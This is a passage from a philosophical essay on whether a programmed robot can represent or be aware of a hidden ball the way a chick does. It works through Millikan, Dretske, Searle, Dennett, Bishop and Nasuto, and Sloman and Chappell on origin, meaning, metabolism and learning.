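Ruth Millikan, one of the philosophers who tie accuracy to biological function, gives origin more importance. On her theory, a trait's function is what it did in earlier generations that explains why it was passed on. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestors survive, so pumping is its function. A state in the chick's brain can be about the hidden ball because its function is to match where hidden things are. If an experimenter secretly removes the ball, the state is mistaken because it fails to do what such states did for the chick's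 ancestors.

This theory has an odd consequence for things without a history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree near him in a swamp, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it doesn't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that its words mean nothing, because it never learned them in contact with the things they refer to. Millikan reached a similar verdict, but on the grounds that such a copy lacks the evolutionary history that would give its states their functions.

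If lightning produced a copy of the chick, the copy would walk to the left-hand screen exactly as the original does, but Millikan's theory implies that it would have no expectation about the ball. The programmed robot differs from the copy because Millikan allows things that people make to have functions derived from their makers' purposes. The programmer wrote the rule so that the robot's model would match the positions of hidden objects. On her theory, the robot's stored position can therefore be accurate or mistaken about the ball, even though its function comes from the programmer.

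Dennett (1994), in *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot*, rejects the claim that "consciousness abhors an artefact", so that only something born could be conscious. He calls this origin chauvinism and compares it with judging wine by its label. A perfect imitation of an expensive wine is a counterfeit, but it tastes just as good. An atom-for-atom copy of a person might have no right to that person's house, but Dennett thinks it absurd to deny that the copy would be conscious. He does allow that a conscious robot might need a long infancy, for the practical reason that letting it learn may be the only feasible way to design everything it needs.

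Dennett's view that Swampman has experiences is persuasive, because it would be strange if a creature's ability to feel pain depended on what had happened to its ancestors. The same reasoning is less persuasive about meaning, because what something is about can depend on its past. A photograph shows one identical twin rather than the other because of who stood in front of the camera, even if the other twin would have produced the same print. So one could accept that Swampman has experiences and still think that it has no memories of Davidson's friends.

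Some robots have controllers that nobody wrote. Lund and Miglino's evolved robot turned left at walls because earlier controllers that did so had scored better. By Millikan's standard, the turn seems to have a function of its own, much as the chick's expectation does.

An evolved rule can be the robot's own even though people chose the scoring, just as a sheepdog's tendency to circle a flock is its own even though shepherds chose which dogs to breed. Researchers could evolve the hidden-object rule, and the result might match, line for line, the one a programmer typed. Anyone who thinks that origin matters would then have to say that two identical programs, running in identical robots, have their functions in different ways. Millikan can accept this, as she accepts the verdict on Swampman. People who find it implausible have a reason to doubt her theory. Without some theory like hers, the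 difference in origin has no bearing on what the robot is aware of.

### Whose knowledge it is

In *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots* (2005), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman and the biologist Jackie Chappell mention a common complaint that a designed system isn't intelligent, because everything it does results from its designer's decisions and not its own.

The complaint confuses a rule with what the robot finds out by using it. The programmer decided that the robot should keep hidden objects in its model, and the robot did not choose that rule, just as the chick did not choose its own. But the programmer did not decide that the ball is behind the left-hand screen, and may not know that it rolled there. If the robot is alone in the room, it has the only record of where the ball is.

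Fred Dretske, whom Burge also counts among his opponents, offered a more careful reason for distinguishing an individual's own knowledge from what it merely received. He began with a puzzle about how meaning can affect behaviour. *Robot Intentionality V*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains the puzzle using Dretske's comparison to a vending machine. The machine responds to a coin's size, weight and material, not its value, so a worthless metal disc with the same physical properties works just as well. Similarly, a state in a chick's brain moves the chick's legs through electrical and chemical properties, and the fact that the state is about a ball seems to have no effect.

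Dretske's solution was to ask how the state came to control the behaviour. Suppose a chick pecks at striped caterpillars, which taste bitter. At first, the brain state that occurs when a striped caterpillar is in view does not stop the pecking. After a few bitter mouthfuls, the state starts to stop it. Learning gave the state this role because the state indicated striped caterpillars. If it had occurred at random, the bitter taste would not have followed it reliably and the chick would not have made the connection. So the fact that the state indicates striped caterpillars helps explain why the chick now leaves them alone.

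The chick's unlearned expectation has no such history. The chick would have had it however hidden objects behaved in its own world, and Wood and colleagues' chicks seem to have kept it even in a virtual world that contradicted it. Dretske held that natural selection can explain why animals with a certain instinct exist, but that the meaning of the underlying state does not explain why a particular animal acts on it. Similarly, the programmer's knowledge explains why a robot has a typed rule, but the rule's meaning does not explain why the robot acts on it. Dretske's requirement therefore groups programmed rules with instinct rather than with learned knowledge, so it gives no grounds for crediting the chick with an expectation while denying one to the robot.

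Wood and colleagues suggest that the chick's brain learned the expectation before hatching, from waves of activity in its own eyes. Even if they are right, it makes little difference, because the relevant state would have got its role from moving patches on the retina, when there were no hidden objects for it to indicate.

The robot Cog shows how awkward the requirement can become. Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein began building this humanoid at MIT in the 1990s, and Dennett was on the team. Cog's elbows had motors sticking out of them, so the team planned to cover these with a sensitive skin that would set off an alarm when touched. They hoped Cog would quickly learn not to bump its elbows, but if it didn't, they would have to wire that behavior in. Dennett also expected the team to copy much of what Cog learned into its successor, Cog-II, as innate equipment.

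If this had worked, then by Dretske's standard the meaning of the first robot's alarm signals would explain why it pulled its arm away. Cog-II might have the same circuits and pull its arm away at the same moment, but the meaning of its signals would not explain the movement until it had bumped into a few things itself. The same would apply whenever engineers train a network once and copy it into a thousand machines.

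A defender of Dretske can reply that Dretske was explaining why a circuit is there, and that the two robots' circuits are there for different reasons. That seems right, but it also means that his distinction has little to do with awareness. Both robots would register that something was touching an elbow and use that information, and a robot with a rule that a programmer typed in can likewise be functionally aware of where the ball went.

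### The man inside the robot

Another complaint is that the robot's symbols mean nothing to the robot, however it acquired them. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man in a room with a rule book in English. People outside push Chinese writing under the door. The man can't read Chinese, so he looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and pushes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that the man understands nothing of the conversation, and that a computer running the same rules wouldn't understand it either, because it too has only rules for manipulating shapes.

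Some critics thought Searle's Chinese room lacked a connection to the world. Their "robot reply" was to put the program in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be causally connected to the things they stand for. Searle answered that this concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He also thought it wouldn't help, since the man in the room could be put inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives would come from the camera and some of those he sends out would move the limbs, but he wouldn't know this.

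In the hidden ball example, the man might receive a slip that reads "K7 gone, edge S1". The book tells him to copy "K7" into a particular box on a chart and then send out "F4". The robot drives to the left-hand screen, but the man does not know that there is a ball or a screen.

Functionalists usually answer that if anything understands, it is the whole system rather than the man. He is like a processor chip, or a single neuron in the chick, and nobody expects a neuron to know where the ball is. Searle replied that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The man would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Functionalists can say that his head would now contain two systems, only one of which speaks English. Each side finds the other's intuition incredible, and we can't tell from the story alone which is right.

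Bishop and Nasuto (2026) point out in *From Maps to Metabolism* that Searle thought brains were machines and that another machine with the same causal powers could think. He denied only that running a program was enough. His argument therefore does not depend on who wrote the program. The man in the Chinese room would understand no more Chinese if his rule book had evolved, or if a network had learned its contents from a million conversations.

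Bishop and Nasuto argue that a robot with sensors is as sealed off from the world as the man in the room. They credit the point to Alexander Lerchner, who follows a signal through the robot. A sensor turns light or pressure into a smoothly varying voltage, and a converter calibrated by an engineer turns the voltage into digits. The program receives only these digits, and the motors turn its output back into movement.

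Something similar happens in a chick, though. Light from the ball ends at the retina, and only nerve signals go any further. If turning light into something else were enough to cut a system off from the world, the chick would be cut off too. The argument therefore needs some difference between digits and nerve signals, and Bishop and Nasuto find it in the idea that computation exists only for an observer. They take an example from Spencer and colleagues of an electronic gate with two inputs:

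| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means "true" | If 0 V means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The gate computes "and" on the first reading, since its output is true only when both inputs are, and "or" on the second. Nothing in the gate determines which function it computes, so Bishop and Nasuto conclude that the computation is a description that people apply to it. They think such a description can't produce experience, because experience must depend on what a system is in itself.

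The example is correct, but it may not matter much for a robot. Suppose that input 1 is at 5 V when the ball has gone left, input 2 is at 5 V when the way is clear, and an output of 5 V starts the wheels. The robot then sets off only when the ball has gone left and the way is clear, no matter what anyone calls the voltages. Bishop and Nasuto quote a reply of this kind from Ryota Kanai: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." On his view, consciousness depends on the physical pattern of causes in a system, and that pattern exists without an observer.

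Bishop and Nasuto respond that "the right pattern of causes" still describes a type of system that physically different things could share, so somebody has to decide what belongs to it. This is unconvincing because "self-producing organism", their own candidate for what matters, also describes a type. Chicks and oak trees both belonged to that type before there were biologists to decide that they did.

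Critics of the view that computation is enough for experience also use an argument that originated with Hilary Putnam. With a suitable scheme for matching states, one could pair the states that a rock passes through in a minute with the states of any program, so if computation were enough for experience, rocks would have experiences. Functionalists usually answer that a system runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly to inputs it didn't receive. A robot that follows a ball to the left would have gone right if the ball had gone right, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that.

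Dennett thinks that building a robot makes the problem of meaning much like the one we face with a child. In the discussion printed with his paper, he says that someone monitoring the face-tracking program of the robot Cog could watch an internal data structure follow a face as it moved. If Cog ever talked about Chicago, people would judge whether it knew what it was talking about the same way they would with a young child. This is a good answer to the worry that a robot's symbols have no connection to things, but Searle could grant the connection and still ask whether it amounts to understanding.

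### Something at stake

Bishop and Nasuto hold that experience depends on metabolism. The molecules in a living cell continually rebuild one another, a process that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called autopoiesis, or self-production. By contrast, factories make a robot's parts and engineers replace them. A hungry chick will die if it doesn't eat, so food matters to it, but nothing in the robot depends in this way on finding the ball. Nasuto and Bishop had earlier coined "tin-can robotics" for the hope that better sensors and cleverer behaviour would make up for a robot's lack of metabolism.

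On this theory, too, it doesn't matter that a programmer wrote the rules. A robot that had learned the hidden-object rule for itself would fail for the same reason as one whose programmer wrote it. If a chemist assembled a working chick from its atoms, the chick would presumably have experiences, because it would maintain itself from then on. Bishop and Nasuto don't restrict experience to biology, and they leave open the possibility that an artificial system could one day have the right organisation.

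Bishop and Nasuto support their view with an experiment in which researchers including Nasuto grew rat neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a small mobile robot. The robot sent the neurons signals from its sensors and took commands from them. Bishop and Nasuto report that the system showed no sign of agency or understanding, and conclude that living tissue isn't enough unless it belongs to an organism that maintains itself. But the culture also lacked nearly all the circuits of a rat's brain, so a functionalist would have predicted the same result. The experiment therefore can't show that metabolism made the difference.

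The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen gave a mathematical account of self-production, and his student Aloisius Louie developed it further. Rosen called an organism "closed to efficient causation", meaning roughly that whatever makes each of its parts is made inside the organism. Bishop and Nasuto cite Louie's proof that this closure is all or nothing, so engineers could not reach it by adding one mechanical part after another. If the proof is sound, it describes a difference in kind between chicks and existing robots. It doesn't show that experience requires the closure, since "experience" is not a term in the mathematics.

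A bacterium produces itself, so if having something at stake in this sense were sufficient for experience, bacteria would have experiences. Bishop and Nasuto come close to accepting this when they call consciousness an intrinsic property of living organisation. Someone who rejects functionalism because it implies that rocks have experiences might also hesitate to accept that bacteria do.

Dennett thinks that things could matter to a robot. The team building the robot Cog intended to give it preferences and make it as responsible as possible for its own welfare. Dennett argued that the reasons for saying something mattered to Cog would exactly parallel the reasons people give for animals, so most of the burden of proof would fall on anyone who denied it. This argument doesn't settle the dispute. Cog's designers could have switched off its preferences and left the rest of the robot intact,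 whereas a chick that stopped maintaining itself would soon die. Whether that difference has anything to do with experience depends on which theory of consciousness is true.

### Competences that produce new ones

The remaining objection is that programmed rules are rigid. The early Lorenz would have said the same about instincts. *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* explains that he divided behaviour sharply into innate and learned components and held that experience does not modify the innate ones. But in his essay on Kant, he writes that solid structures support an organism, although they also take away some of its freedom. A horse can do far more than an amoeba because it has many more of these structures.

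Sloman and Chappell replace the sharp division with a range of cases. Biologists call species precocial if their young can look after themselves soon after birth, like chicks and deer, and altricial if their young are helpless at first, like humans and many hunting mammals. Sloman and Chappell apply the terms to single skills, since most species have a mixture. Evolution tends to fix a skill in advance when the young can't practise it, as with blackcaps that migrate alone for the first time, or when a mistake would kill them. Learning is more useful when the environment is unpredictable. Conditions that a species has never met are like the kinds of situation a programmer did not foresee. No inherited response will fit them, so the individual animal has to learn.

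Engineers can build skills into a machine or let it learn them. Sloman and Chappell suggest that a flight controller should have its skills from the start, while a robot that looks after elderly people should be able to learn new ones without going back to the factory. Their paper *Natural and Artificial Meta-Configured Altricial Information-Processing Systems* analyses trade-offs common to evolution and engineering design.

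Sloman and Chappell's most useful idea is that the ability to learn is itself partly innate. Rats readily learn to connect the taste of water with sickness and a ringing bell with an electric shock, but in one study they could not connect the bell with sickness or the taste with a shock. The rats' inherited learning mechanism determined which connections they could make. Sloman and Chappell think humans and some other animals inherit a more powerful mechanism, which lets them acquire small units of knowledge and action through play, then store and combine them. A baby that can pick things up and move its hand to its mouth may combine the two into a new unit for putting things in its mouth.

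On a small scale, a program can find solutions that its programmers did not write. In a demonstration that Sloman and Chappell describe, an agent follows programmed rules for searching and storing. It searches for a sequence of actions that will solve a problem, and gives up if the search takes too long. When it solves an easy problem, it stores the solution as a single action for use in later searches. After practising on the right problems, it can suddenly solve fairly difficult counting tasks that it would have given up on before.

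### Giving up a starting assumption

Humans can revise even very basic assumptions, at least in one sense. For centuries people assumed that physical space obeys Euclid's geometry, and Kant thought this was knowable a priori. According to Einstein's general theory of relativity, space does not exactly obey it, and Arthur Eddington's observations of starlight during a 1919 eclipse supported the theory. Sloman (2020), in *Varieties Of Evolved Forms Of Consciousness, Including Mathematical Consciousness*, points out that Einstein and Eddington refuted a theory about physical space, not Pythagoras' theorem, which is still true in a Euclidean space.

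Physicists who accept relativity still see rooms much as everyone else does. Lorenz noticed something similar about atomic physics, where he thought ordinary notions of space and causality break down, though people still live by them. Illusions are an even clearer case. Someone can measure the two bars in the Ponzo illusion, know they are equal, and still see one as longer. The measurement changes what the person believes about the bars but not the visual system's assumption about converging lines.

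A robot can contain the same division. Its reasoning program might store the statement that the chair has moved while the filter that estimates the robot's position still treats every landmark as fixed. The important facts about a rule are therefore its place in the program and whether any other part can change it. Shakey could replace a false statement about a door but not its assumption about where new objects would appear, because no part of the program checked that assumption.

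The hidden-object rule, as typed, is also beyond the robot's power to revise. But the programmer could have typed in a starting estimate instead. Suppose the robot begins as if it had already watched 100 objects go behind screens and found 99 of them there afterwards. It then adds its own observations:

expected chance of finding the object = (99 + times found there) / (100 + times checked).

The robot is programmed to start with a 99% probability that a hidden object is behind the original screen. In a world where hidden objects always turn up behind the other screen, that probability falls to 50% after 98 checks and to about 10% after 900. Wood and colleagues' chicks kept choosing the original screen after thousands of such events. If they did so because they expected to find the object there, the robot's programmed assumption would be easier to revise than the chicks' innate one.

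The formula for revising the estimate would remain fixed. It treats all screens alike, so if objects vanished only behind red ones, the robot would never discover this. A programmer could add a rule for noticing such patterns, but the robot would then depend on that rule. Fixed rules also limit what animals can learn, as the rats tested with bells and tastes show, and a system with no fixed way of learning could not begin to learn.

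Still, humans have a very large advantage over the robots described so far. They can state an assumption they have always relied on, doubt it, and build instruments to test it, often with help from people who doubted it first. No argument considered here shows that a programmed machine could never do this, so for now it is best to treat the advantage as a difference of degree. In the robot with the chair, the assumption that landmarks stay put may be just a zero in the filter. Before the robot could question that assumption, an engineer would have to give it a way to represent what the zero implies about the room.
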